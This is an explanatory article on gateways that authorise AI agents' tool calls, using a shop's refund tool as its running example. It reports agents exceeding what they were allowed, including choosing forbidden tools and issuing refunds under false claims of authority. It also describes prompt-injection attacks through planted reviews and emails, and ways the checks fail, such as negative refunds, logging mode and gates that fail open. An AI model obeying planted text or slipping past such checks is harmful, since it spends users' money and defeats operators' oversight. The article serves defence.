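For the agent's half of the check, a newly registered agent has a set of read-only permissions and needs a grant for anything more. For a destructive tool, both the agent's team and the tool's owner have to approve the grant. For outside services such as Jira, a separate service run by Snap's security team stores each user's credentials and adds that user's credentials to the call, so Jira treats the call as coming from them. The gateway therefore doesn't need a single credential that can access everyone's accounts.

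By October 2026, the gateway covered more than 60 MCP servers and over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October, employees and Casper, Snap's internal agent, made about 1.6 million calls through it. Automated workloads under service accounts make several million more each week. Those calls carry no person's permissions, so they depend entirely on what Snap has allowed the service account to do. These figures don't measure how often the two-sided rule stops a harmful call.

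Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, decided against separate accounts for agents. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that these would add a second set of permissions to manage and obscure which person is responsible. Agents that use Cloudflare's internal MCP servers instead have the permissions of the employee they work for. The drawback is that an agent's mistakes can be recorded as the employee's. In Roe-Meschke and Johnson's hypothetical example, an engineer named Joe is closing tickets by hand while his agent wrongly closes thousands of others, and the ticket system records all of it as Joe's work.

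Cloudflare's WriteGuard layer adds the agent's session to the record, so people can tell Joe's changes from the agent's. It can also block particular tools outright, and Cloudflare uses it to stop agents from merging code. Under this design, the supervisor's agent could issue the $750 refund unless the shop had disabled the refund tool. Snap's rule lets the shop give an agent less authority than its user, but the shop must maintain a second list of grants.

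### When every identity is correct

Tymshare's "switch hats" repair worked because the compiler's programmer knew which file name came from the user. A language model does not firmly separate the user's request from a stranger's product review, and the resulting call does not reliably show which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, unlike the classic kind, which engineers can fix.

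Identity checks help with the cracked kettle, where the planted review contains a request for a $480 refund on another buyer's order. The refund service will refuse if it checks that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. But when a supervisor asks the agent to handle the complaint, that check no longer applies, because supervisors may refund any order. The token correctly names both the supervisor, whose limit is $2,000, and the agent, whose limit is $500, so the $480 refund passes Snap's rule. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of attack: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

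Giving the agent less authority for each task removes some of these openings. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The tool can authenticate its caller, but it can't determine that an email caused the call. If the first agent had been able to pass on only read permission, the payment would have failed.

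*DelegateGuard* (2026) shows that such narrowing can keep data from reaching destinations outside the grant and stop an agent from widening its own permissions or using them after the user has withdrawn them. But the paper also proves that a check that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. If the shop lets its agent reply publicly to reviews, an injected instruction could make it post a customer's home address in a reply, even though every identity in the call is correct.

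David C points to a stricter rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's review, the shop's agent would lose the refund tool, so the planted instruction would fail. The agent also couldn't refund the kettle after reading the reviews, so a person or a separate agent would have to do it. To apply the rule, the shop would need a record of whose text the model had read. An access token doesn't contain one, and Snap's token identifies only the requester and the agent.

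## What can a gateway decide from a single typed call?

Assume that the shop has closed the routes around its gateway and that every call arrives with a token that correctly names the caller. The gateway now has one refund request to allow or refuse. It computes a function of four inputs:

`decide(principal, tool, arguments, context) → allow or deny`

The first three come from the token and the call. The context holds facts that the gateway gets from sources the model can't write to, such as the gateway's clock. The function contains no language model and keeps no state between calls, so the same inputs always produce the same result.

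The model writes two of the function's four inputs, the tool and the arguments. If a planted product review has taken over the model, the attacker in effect chooses both, so the function has to return an acceptable answer for every possible combination of them.

### What a schema can check

So far the shop's schema requires only two strings and an integer. That stops a refund of "forty", but minus 100 is an integer and so is ten million, and any text will do as an order number. The specification, JSON Schema (2022), has a vocabulary of keywords for restricting values further. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol has let tool authors use any keyword in this version of JSON Schema. The shop might tighten its arguments like this:

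```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 2000 },
    "reason": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The maximum is $2,000 because supervisors use the same tool. The pattern accepts one capital letter, a hyphen and four digits. Without the `^` and `$`, JSON Schema would accept any string that contains a match, including "A-1001 and then B-2002". The last line rejects arguments that the tool doesn't declare, so a call that adds `"approved_by": "manager"` gets an error.

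The shop could also restrict `reason` to an enumeration, a fixed list of values such as "damaged", "late" and "wrong item". An attacker could then no longer use the field to pass text to whoever reads it. But staff reviewing refunds would learn only that the kettle was damaged, and they might want to know that it arrived cracked.

A schema can also make one argument depend on another. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built two versions of a bank-transfer tool in which transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. In one, the rule appeared only in the English description, while in the other it was an if/then condition in the schema. Caldeira sent each a $12,500 transfer without the code.

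Under the description-only version, the call reached the bank's ledger, which applied the rule and rejected the transfer. The agent received "transfer rejected" and stopped. Under the strict version, the tool's server rejected the call before it reached the ledger and named the missing field. The agent copied the code from the user's prompt and succeeded on its second attempt. Caldeira left the code out of the first call on purpose, so the demonstration shows how the mechanism works but provides little evidence of how often models make this mistake.

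Either a gateway or the tool's server can check a call against the tool's schema. All of Caldeira's calls passed through a gateway, but it only forwarded them, and the server did the check. A team that relies on its gateway for this should send a malformed call and see whether the gateway rejects it.

The approval code was a fixed string printed in the schema, where the model could read it. A schema can require the right code, but it can't check whether anybody approved the transfer. Caldeira says that a real bank would verify the approval on the server.

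### Adding the caller's identity

To limit the agent to $500 and supervisors to $2,000 on the same tool, the gateway needs rules that check both the arguments and the caller's identity. In AWS's AgentCore gateway, customers write those rules in Cedar.

The caller's token is typically a JSON Web Token, a short list of statements about the caller, called claims, that the authorization server signs. Changing a claim invalidates the signature. When a tool call arrives, the gateway combines the token and the call into one Cedar request. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes this mapping, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* adds the current time to it.

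| Part of the Cedar request | Taken from | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's subject claim | Authorization server |
| Tags on the principal | Other claims, such as a role | Authorization server |
| Action | The tool's name | Model |
| Resource | The gateway that received the call | Shop's configuration |
| `context.input` | The tool's arguments | Model |
| `context.system.now` | The time | Gateway |

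A gateway rule is only as reliable as the inputs it reads. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a sample rule permits bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the token, so the model can't invent it, but the model supplies the quantity. The rule blocks discount calls with a quantity below 50, but it doesn't verify how many items the customer ordered. If the discount tool trusts the quantity in the call instead of looking up the order, a model could get the discount on an order of five items by writing 50.

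Another sample rule in the same article forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule gets the current time from the gateway but reads the order date from `context.input`, which the model fills in. AWS writes that the gateway will deny any refund issued after the 90 days, but this is true only if the model gives the correct order date. A model could get an old order past the check by entering last week's date, so the refund service should look up the order date itself.

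A rule can also compare an argument with a claim in the user's token. Suppose customers sign in before they talk to the agent, their tokens contain a customer number, and the refund tool takes a customer number as an argument. A Cedar rule can require the two numbers to match. The agent then can't request a refund under another customer's number, even if text it has read persuades it to try.

But the model could still send the right customer number with somebody else's order number. The policy can check only the call, the token and the time, none of which shows who placed order B-2002. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives related advice about the identifiers that tools return for things like shopping carts. Such an identifier is a name and not a capability, so a server that authenticates its callers should check the caller's authorisation every time a call uses one.

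### The shop's policy

The shop's rules for refunds could look like this in Cedar:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundDesk___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-2:123456789012:gateway/shop"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support_agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
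};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundDesk___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-2:123456789012:gateway/shop"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 0 };
```

The long string identifies the shop's gateway. The `permit` lets callers with the support agent's role refund up to $500, and the `forbid` blocks zero and negative refunds for everyone. With the tightened schema, the gateway should respond to four calls as follows.

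| Caller's role | Amount | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 450 | Allow | The permit matches and the forbid doesn't |
| Support agent | 900 | Deny | No permit matches |
| Warehouse agent | 450 | Deny | No permit matches |
| Support agent | Missing | Reject as malformed | The schema requires an amount |

No rule mentions the warehouse agent. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits, so the shop doesn't have to list everyone who isn't allowed to issue refunds. A gateway attached to an empty set of policies refuses every tool call.

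According to AWS, the engine denies a call if any forbid matches. Otherwise it allows the call if at least one permit matches, and denies it if none does. The order of the rules makes no difference and no rule can refer to another, so the shop can add a permit for supervisors' refunds up to $2,000 without rereading the first permit. The new permit can't override the ban on negative refunds.

An exception in a forbid does not itself grant permission. If the shop forbids refunds above $500 unless the caller is a supervisor, the forbid doesn't apply to supervisors, but they still need a permit that allows the refund. Because a forbid overrides any permit, the shop can also use one as an emergency stop. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a forbid with no conditions, which blocks every tool call through the gateway.

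The forbid rule in the shop's policy repeats the schema's minimum, in case nothing enforces the schema. chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a hands-on test from March 2026, shows why this is useful. Its policy permitted refunds below $1,000. The gateway allowed $999.99 and refused $1,000 and $2,000, but it also allowed a refund of minus $100, which is below the limit. The test tool approved everything it received, but a real payment service might reject a negative refund or charge the customer.

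In the same test, the $2,000 refund went through when the gateway was in logging mode, which evaluates the rules and records the results without enforcing them. This mode is useful for trying out a new rule on live traffic, but the shop has no enforced refund limit while the mode is on.

### Checking the rules against the tools

A misspelt argument name in a policy could make a rule useless. To catch such mistakes, AgentCore generates a Cedar schema from the tools' declarations, much as Lupine generated stubs from an interface module. The schema defines which names and types a policy may use but, unlike a stub, carries no calls.

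According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes one action with its own typed input. A JSON string becomes a Cedar `String`, an integer becomes a `Long`, a boolean becomes a `Bool`, and a number that may have a fractional part becomes a `Decimal`. Cedar (2025) publishes an open-source generator that does the same job for any MCP server. In its format, the refund tool would come out roughly like this:

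```
type process_refundInput = {
  "amount": Long,
  "order_id": String,
  "reason": String
};

action "process_refund" appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [McpServer],
  context: { "input": process_refundInput }
};
```

If the tool's author had left `amount` out of the required list, the generator would have marked it as optional with a question mark after its name. The generated schema can't be more precise than the declaration, so if a tool takes one long string called `request`, the policy's author has only a single `String` to write rules about.

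AgentCore then validates each policy against the schema. The validator reports a rule that misspells an argument's name, as in `context.input.ammount`, compares the amount with the text "500", or reads an optional argument without first checking that it is present. Cedar's developers proved that a policy that passes validation won't cause most kinds of error when it runs. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and then tested the production code extensively against the Lean version. The guarantee excludes a few cases, such as sums too large for a 64-bit integer.

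The proof also assumes that each request matches the schema, and by default Cedar leaves that check to the application. If a request doesn't match, a valid rule can still fail with an error, and Cedar ignores any rule that fails. This is harmless with the shop's policy, because a call with no amount would make both rules fail, and the gateway would deny the call since no permit would remain.

Suppose the shop had instead written an unconditional permit for the support agent and a forbid on amounts above $500. A call with no amount would cause an error in the forbid, so Cedar would ignore that rule, apply the permit and allow the call. If the refund tool treated a missing amount as a request to refund the whole order, the agent could refund more than $500. The validator would have accepted both rules, because the schema marked the amount as required. It is safer to put the limit inside the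 permit, where an error leads to a refusal.

There is some evidence that malformed arguments reach the rules in practice. When chaosreload sent an amount as text to a tool that expected a number, the error came from policy evaluation, which suggests no earlier schema check caught it.

Changing a tool can cause the same trouble. If the shop renames `amount` to `amount_cents`, any old rule that reads `amount` will fail, so neither the permit nor the forbid will apply. An outdated forbid can therefore let calls through, whereas in RMI a call from an outdated stub fails. Cedar's documentation strongly recommends reviewing policies after every schema change.

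### Finding rules that always or never apply

Because a rule can fit the tools and still be wrong, AWS also runs Cedar Analysis, a program that translates policies into logical formulas and works out how they would treat every possible request. It can do this because Cedar has no loops and its rules can't store anything between requests.

The analysis can find permits that allow nothing. In AWS's example, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, because the author typed "and" instead of "or". The analysis also finds permits that allow everything, such as one for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which looks like a limit to someone skimming the file.

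One rule can also cancel another. If one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500, the permit never has any effect. AWS checks the whole set of policies for logical errors like this when someone attaches policies to a gateway, and if it finds one, the operation fails with a description of the problem. In the March test, the gateway rejected a permit with no conditions as overly permissive, although chaosreload notes that a setting overrides this.

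The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy and report, for each action, whether the new version allows more requests than the old one or exactly the same ones. Such a comparison would expose the mistake in AWS's sample rule for John, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. But somebody would have to write the correct version first, because the analysis works only on Cedar code and can't compare a policy with a sentence in the shop's handbook.

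AWS offers a service that writes the rule from an English sentence. A language model drafts it, and the validator and the analysis check the draft and guide corrections. This model is separate from the agent and runs before any call arrives. When chaosreload asked for refunds to be possible only below $1,000, the service took about 17 seconds to produce the equivalent of a handwritten rule. That kind of rule allowed a refund of minus $100. The English sentence set no minimum either, and no step in the process checked for one.

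### Hiding tools

When an agent requests the list of tools, it hasn't written any arguments yet, so the gateway can't fully evaluate the refund rule. Instead, it uses partial evaluation, which fills in the known inputs and leaves the others unknown.

The warehouse agent fails the permit's test for the support agent's role. The permit joins its conditions with "and", so the whole condition is false for any amount, and the gateway leaves `process_refund` off the warehouse agent's list. The support agent passes the role test, so only `context.input.amount <= 500` is left to check. Some amounts satisfy that condition, so the tool stays on the support agent's list.

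Hiding tools saves the model from futile attempts and shortens what it has to read, but the protection comes from the gateway checking every tool call, whether or not the tool was on the list. AWS overstates the benefit of hiding tools when it argues that this removes a whole class of risk because a model "can't attempt to invoke a tool it doesn't know exists". A planted review could contain the tool's name, and the client could send the call, which the gateway would then refuse. Docker's gateway also uses Cedar but doesn't filter the list, which can include tools that the gateway will refuse to run, according to Docker's *MCP policy reference*.

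The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows a server's tool list to depend on the caller's authorisation but forbids the server from changing it as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. A gateway therefore can't hide the refund tool just because the agent has read a stranger's review. The shop would have to give the agent a new token with fewer permissions, or leave the tool on the list and refuse the call.

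### Limits on types and size

Cedar's narrow set of types helps make its policies easy to analyse, but it also limits the policies the shop can write. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, and `Decimal` values can have at most four decimal places, according to AWS's *Limitations*. That is enough for dollars and cents but not for some exchange rates.

Cedar has no regular expressions either, only a `like` operator with `*` as a wildcard, so the order-number pattern has to stay in the JSON Schema. Wildcards can also match more than their author intended. If the shop had an email tool and permitted only recipients that match `*@shop.example`, the string "thief@elsewhere.example, staff@shop.example" would match. A tool that accepts comma-separated recipients would send the message to both addresses.

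Types that look equivalent can differ between the two schemas. JSON Schema accepts both 500 and 500.0 as numbers. In chaosreload's test, the refund tool declared its amount as a `number`, which must be a `Decimal` in Cedar. The gateway converted 500 to a `Long` and returned an error, so only 500.0 worked. The shop's tool avoids this because it declares the amount as an integer.

The gateway also limits the size of policies and schemas, and AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists these limits as fixed:

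| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| One policy | 10 KB |
| All policies for one gateway, within a policy engine | 200 KB |
| Policies in one policy engine | 1,000 |
| Combined schema for one policy engine | 400 KB |

The shop's permit is about 330 bytes, so a gateway would hit its size limit at roughly 600 policies that long, before the shop reached 1,000.

The schema limit matters more for a large company, because it covers every tool on every gateway attached to the engine. By default, AWS lets a gateway have 100 targets with up to 1,000 tools each, but a gateway with that many tools would have only about four bytes of schema per tool. In the open-source generator's sample output, a tool with two arguments takes nearly 300 bytes. If AWS's entries are similar in size, one engine has room for about 1,400 such tools, and fewer if they take more arguments. Snap's gateway has over 1,100 tools, so a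 company with that many might not fit them all in one engine. AWS suggests removing unused tools or giving different gateways separate engines, but with separate engines the company would have to keep any shared rules consistent across them.

### The guarantee

Bhattarai and Vu state their theorem about denied actions in formal terms. They describe a gateway's language as a tuple (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite set of action types, T is the type system for their parameters, P is the set of conditions that policies can use, and σ is the decision function. For an action *a* with given parameters and context, σ(*a*, params, ctx) is either allow or deny. The caller's identity is part of the context. The theorem then runs roughly as follows:

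> Suppose σ is correctly implemented, is deterministic, contains no language model, and mediates every action. Then no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside A, or an action for which σ(*a*, params, ctx) = deny.

The assumptions rule out running a denied action, and an action outside A can't run because the gateway has no code for it. This result doesn't depend on the model's skill, its training or the text it has read, so it holds even if an attacker controls every word the model writes.

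The ban on language models inside σ is essential because an attacker could write an argument for approval in the `reason` field. If a model read that field to help decide, the decision would again depend on how a model responds to hostile text.

Each assumption can fail in a real deployment. A policy that allows a refund of minus $100 can satisfy the theorem, because σ correctly computes what the policy's author wrote. AWS states that its gateway always lets MCP prompts and resources through, so its mediation is incomplete. A finite A restricts little if it includes a tool such as `run_command`, which is one action type but takes a string argument that can request almost anything. Bhattarai and Vu accept that their scheme has to exclude free-form execution.

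They also distinguish authorisation from overall safety. Someone with permission to send email can send a harmful email, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. It also doesn't limit how many permitted refunds an agent makes in a row, although InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a newer policy language whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

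The schema and policy can still allow a very large number of calls. The shop's schema accepts any order number made of one letter followed by four digits, which makes 260,000 order numbers, and the policy lets the support agent refund any whole number of dollars from 1 to 500. That leaves 130 million combinations of order and amount. The customer's $40 refund for the kettle and the planted review's $480 refund are both among them, so the function returns allow for both.

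## Does a gateway work better than instructing the model?

Instead of using a gateway, the shop could put rules such as "never refund more than $500" in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. This takes almost no effort and can cover rules that no schema can express, but it fails whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often that happens and how much a check outside the model helps.

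### Hiding tools from the model

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested the simplest kind of rule, which says what tools an agent may use. Uppala collected 507 tool descriptions for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each with a domain such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 handwritten tasks then tempts an agent from one domain to use a tool from another. The tasks come in four groups of 50:

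- a direct request for the forbidden operation
- a request that only implies it
- a request with a false claim of authority
- a harmless request that leads to a forbidden second step

In the first two conditions, the model was given between 71 and 182 tools, some from its own domain and some from the forbidden one. The first condition included no guidance. In the second, the system prompt listed the authorised tools by name and forbade all others, however the task was framed. In the third, a gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

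| Model | No guidance | List of allowed tools in the prompt | Gateway hides the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

According to the paper's abstract, the 48% to 68% range comes from models explicitly instructed to avoid those tools, but the results show that it comes from models given no guidance.

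The instruction helped every model, though it helped Qwen much less than Llama. When a task only implied the forbidden operation, Qwen chose a forbidden tool slightly more often with the instruction (58%) than without it (52%). Haiku was the most susceptible to claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of such cases without the instruction and 22% with it. In one of these tasks, a self-described chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000, and Haiku chose the refund tool.

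The zeros follow from the design. Uppala made the models pick a tool on every task, and they could pick only from the tools they saw, so a program choosing at random would also have scored zero. Uppala's gateway, like AWS's, also checks each call when it arrives, but the guarantee still depends on correct labels and trustworthy identity tokens.

Forcing a choice also prevented the models from declining, so a model with the list in its prompt could obey only by calling an authorised tool that didn't fit the request. Uppala ran a second test in which models could decline, using 100 requests that the authorised tools couldn't satisfy. Haiku made no tool call on 99 of them, with or without the gateway, so some of Haiku's 11.5% in the first test may therefore come from the forced choice. The other two models declined less often. With the prompt alone, Llama made no call on 13 requests and Qwen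 on 35, and with the gateway these numbers rose to 29 and 86.

The second test also included 140 legitimate requests. Compared with the prompt alone, the gateway raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% and lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku stayed below 20% in every condition. The gateway never refused an authorised call, so Qwen's drop must have another cause. Uppala points to the change in the tools visible to the model.

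All three models are small, and Uppala tried only one wording of the instruction. A better prompt or a stronger model might have done better than 4%, but an operator would have to run a similar test to find out, and repeat it after changing the model. Uppala also estimates that naming the allowed tools in a registry of 500 would add about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) to every request, whereas the gateway typically added about 1.5 milliseconds when it produced the tool list.

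### Checking calls against the database

An agent can also break the rules with a tool it is allowed to use. Reddy, Challaram and Basu studied this in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) using tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, which simulates customer service. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has tools and a written policy to follow. At the end, the benchmark checks whether the database is in the right state.

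The simulated airline's tools enforce little of its policy. For example, `cancel_reservation` may check only that the reservation exists before cancelling it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. The agent receives no error and may tell the customer that all went well. When Reddy and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the agent, 78% of its failures left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error. That figure may also include ordinary mistakes that broke no policy.

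Reddy and colleagues then put four fixed checks, which they call gates, in front of the tools. Each gate is a short piece of code that reads the tool's name, the arguments and the current database, then allows or rejects the call. Like a gateway's decision function, it contains no language model. But it can use the database to look up facts that AWS's sample refund rule had to take from the model, such as the date of an order.

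The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 attempts without gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the original gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, as expected if the gates caused it. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

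The agent also became more consistent. Without gates, it completed only 8% of the tasks on all five attempts, compared with 26% with gates.

The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the rejected call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
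| Follow the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

They credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the 12-point gain. When they removed gates one at a time from a set of five, which included one more candidate, removing the cancellation gate lowered success, while removing any other gate raised it by 3 to 6 points. The drop was only 2 points, though, so the cancellation gate's exact share of the gain is uncertain. A gate can also be deterministic and still be wrong, as the baggage gate was 40 times out of 42.

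In one task, the customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, and those without solved it at most once in 16. Reddy and colleagues point out that a firmer instruction wouldn't have helped, because the model had the rule but believed the customer's lie.

A firmer instruction might also prevent the other failures. The agent without gates already had the policy, but Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stressing the four rules would have produced the same gain. The gates also gave a reason with each rejection, which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the agent didn't always recover after a rejection. On one task, it kept running into the same gate and failed all five times.

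If a gate's own code crashes, the system records the error and runs the call anyway. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates wouldn't block legitimate work. In the shop, though, an attacker who found an order number that crashed the refund check could use it to get any refund past the gate.

Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on eight tasks from tau²-bench's online shop, where the tools already enforce many of their own rules. Success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with the gates. The difference could be chance, though they trace most of it to a bug that made one gate reject corrected calls. A shop whose refund service already checks the order and the amount would gain little from a gate that repeats those checks.

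### Turning a written policy into rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which takes time when a policy runs to many pages. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does most of this work, built by the company Corners. It has four steps:

1. An ordinary program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that the condition should restrict. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
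3. An ordinary program checks the resulting rules against the tools' declarations, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. The compiler writes out each surviving rule with the policy sentence behind it.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that forbids `update_reservation_flights` when the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. People still have to write the conditions and the code that evaluates each one. Yu and colleagues wrote 34 conditions for three kinds of business.

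The third step matters because language models write rules that look reasonable but can't work. One clause in the online shop's policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The compiler found this fault by checking which tools can satisfy the condition, and removed those two from the rule. It repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's candidate rules and 13% of the shop's for faults of this kind. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could never have worked.

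A compiled rule can run without errors and still misstate the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that prohibited requesting payment while a bill was overdue. To catch such errors, Yu and colleagues test the rules on recorded conversations from an agent without gates. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully.

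The final sets had ten rules for the airline and five for the online shop. Yu and colleagues tested them on tau²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model, as the agent. The agent had the written policy in its prompt both with and without the gate, so the experiment shows what the gate adds to an instruction. They measured violations with separate sets of handwritten rules, because checking against the compiled rules would have found no violations in anything the gate had let through.

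| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with gate | Shop, prompt only | Shop, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The first row depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change. The measurement requires a new "yes" for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the airline's rate without the gate falls to 36.8% and the shop's to 13.6%. The gate still reduces both, to 2.6% and 5.3%, but the shop's gain in the last row almost disappears. On the airline tasks, the agent also made a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate blocked 226 attempts.

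The compiler failed to turn much of the two policies into rules. It found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of the airline's policy and eight of the twelve sections of the shop's. It missed the shop's restriction on which card may receive a refund and its ban on exchanging an item for the same item. These two omissions account for 21 of the 40 violations that got past the shop's gate.

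The gate enforces other clauses only in part. The airline's agent must list the details of a change before asking for a "yes". The gate can check for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues found no way for a program to check whether the agent had described the change properly. The basic economy rule was too strict and refused cabin upgrades that the policy allows. The gate cannot enforce clauses about what the agent may say, because it receives only tool calls.

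Corners has not released the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't generate them again.

### Stopping planted instructions

None of these tests contained a planted instruction like the one in the shop's product review. To test for such attacks, researchers often use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles everyday tasks in banking, Slack, travel and office work while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. It measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's action.

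*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used it to test rules that restrict a tool's arguments. In the paper's system, also called Progent, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task before the agent sees any outside data. For the cracked kettle, the policy could allow `process_refund` only for order A-1001 and at most $40, which would block the planted $480 refund. An ordinary program then checks every call and, like Cedar, refuses any that no rule allows.

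The model can revise the policy as the agent learns more. A program much like Cedar Analysis compares the old version with the new. If the new version only removes permissions, it takes effect immediately, but if it would allow any additional call, someone has to approve it. In the main test, Shi and colleagues approved every such request automatically to imitate a careless user.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%, according to the first version of its paper, from 2025. A later version reports a cut from 39.9% to 1.0% with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, which completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

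Yu and colleagues later tested Progent themselves on AgentDojo's banking tasks, along with their own gate and three simpler defences, using Gemma in every test. Two of the simpler defences are instructions to the model. One marks the tools' results as data and tells the model to ignore any instructions in them, and the other repeats the user's request after each result. The third has a model choose the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest.

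| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Mark results as data | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Remove unneeded tools | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

This is the most direct comparison of instructions and gates against planted text, and the gates clearly work better. The comparison between Progent and NOMOS isn't neutral, because Yu and colleagues built one of them. They also wrote the policy that NOMOS enforced, since AgentDojo doesn't include one, and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

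Most of Progent's remaining failures came from two requests to pay a bill. The user hadn't said which account to pay, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict the recipient, and money went to the attacker. NOMOS allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the user's account history. That rule stopped the attacks, but it also blocked one of the two legitimate payments, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs with NOMOS, the agent followed a planted instruction and paid someone in the user's account history. The benchmark doesn't count these payments as successful attacks, though the user never asked for them.

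Outside banking, NOMOS held the attack success rate to 3.6% or less, but sometimes the agent completed far fewer tasks. On the Slack tasks, its completion rate when no attack was present fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often require the agent to open links or message people it finds in the workspace, and a rule that accepts only targets the user has named blocks these actions along with attacks.

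Two other groups have retested Progent, with opposite results. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that it largely withstood attacks adapted to the defence. *INFUSE* (2026) reports no clear drop in attacks on agents that work through a shell, and a 64% to 75% loss of useful work on three of the four models for which it measured this. Its conclusions apply only to its own adaptation of Progent. Rules about arguments can check less in a shell, because a shell command is a single string.

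### Would stronger models still need it?

Across these studies, gates worked better than instructions when a program could check the rule using the call and reliable records. The evidence supports using both, because in the two tau²-bench studies the agent still had the written policy in its prompt after the researchers added gates.

A gateway's advantage nearly disappears when an attack stays within the rules. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which planted text changes a detail of the task the user requested. In one, a buyer's evidence about a damaged item misleads the agent into refunding $1,074.99 instead of the $899.99 authorised in the order record. These attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with a defence that checked tool calls against a policy.

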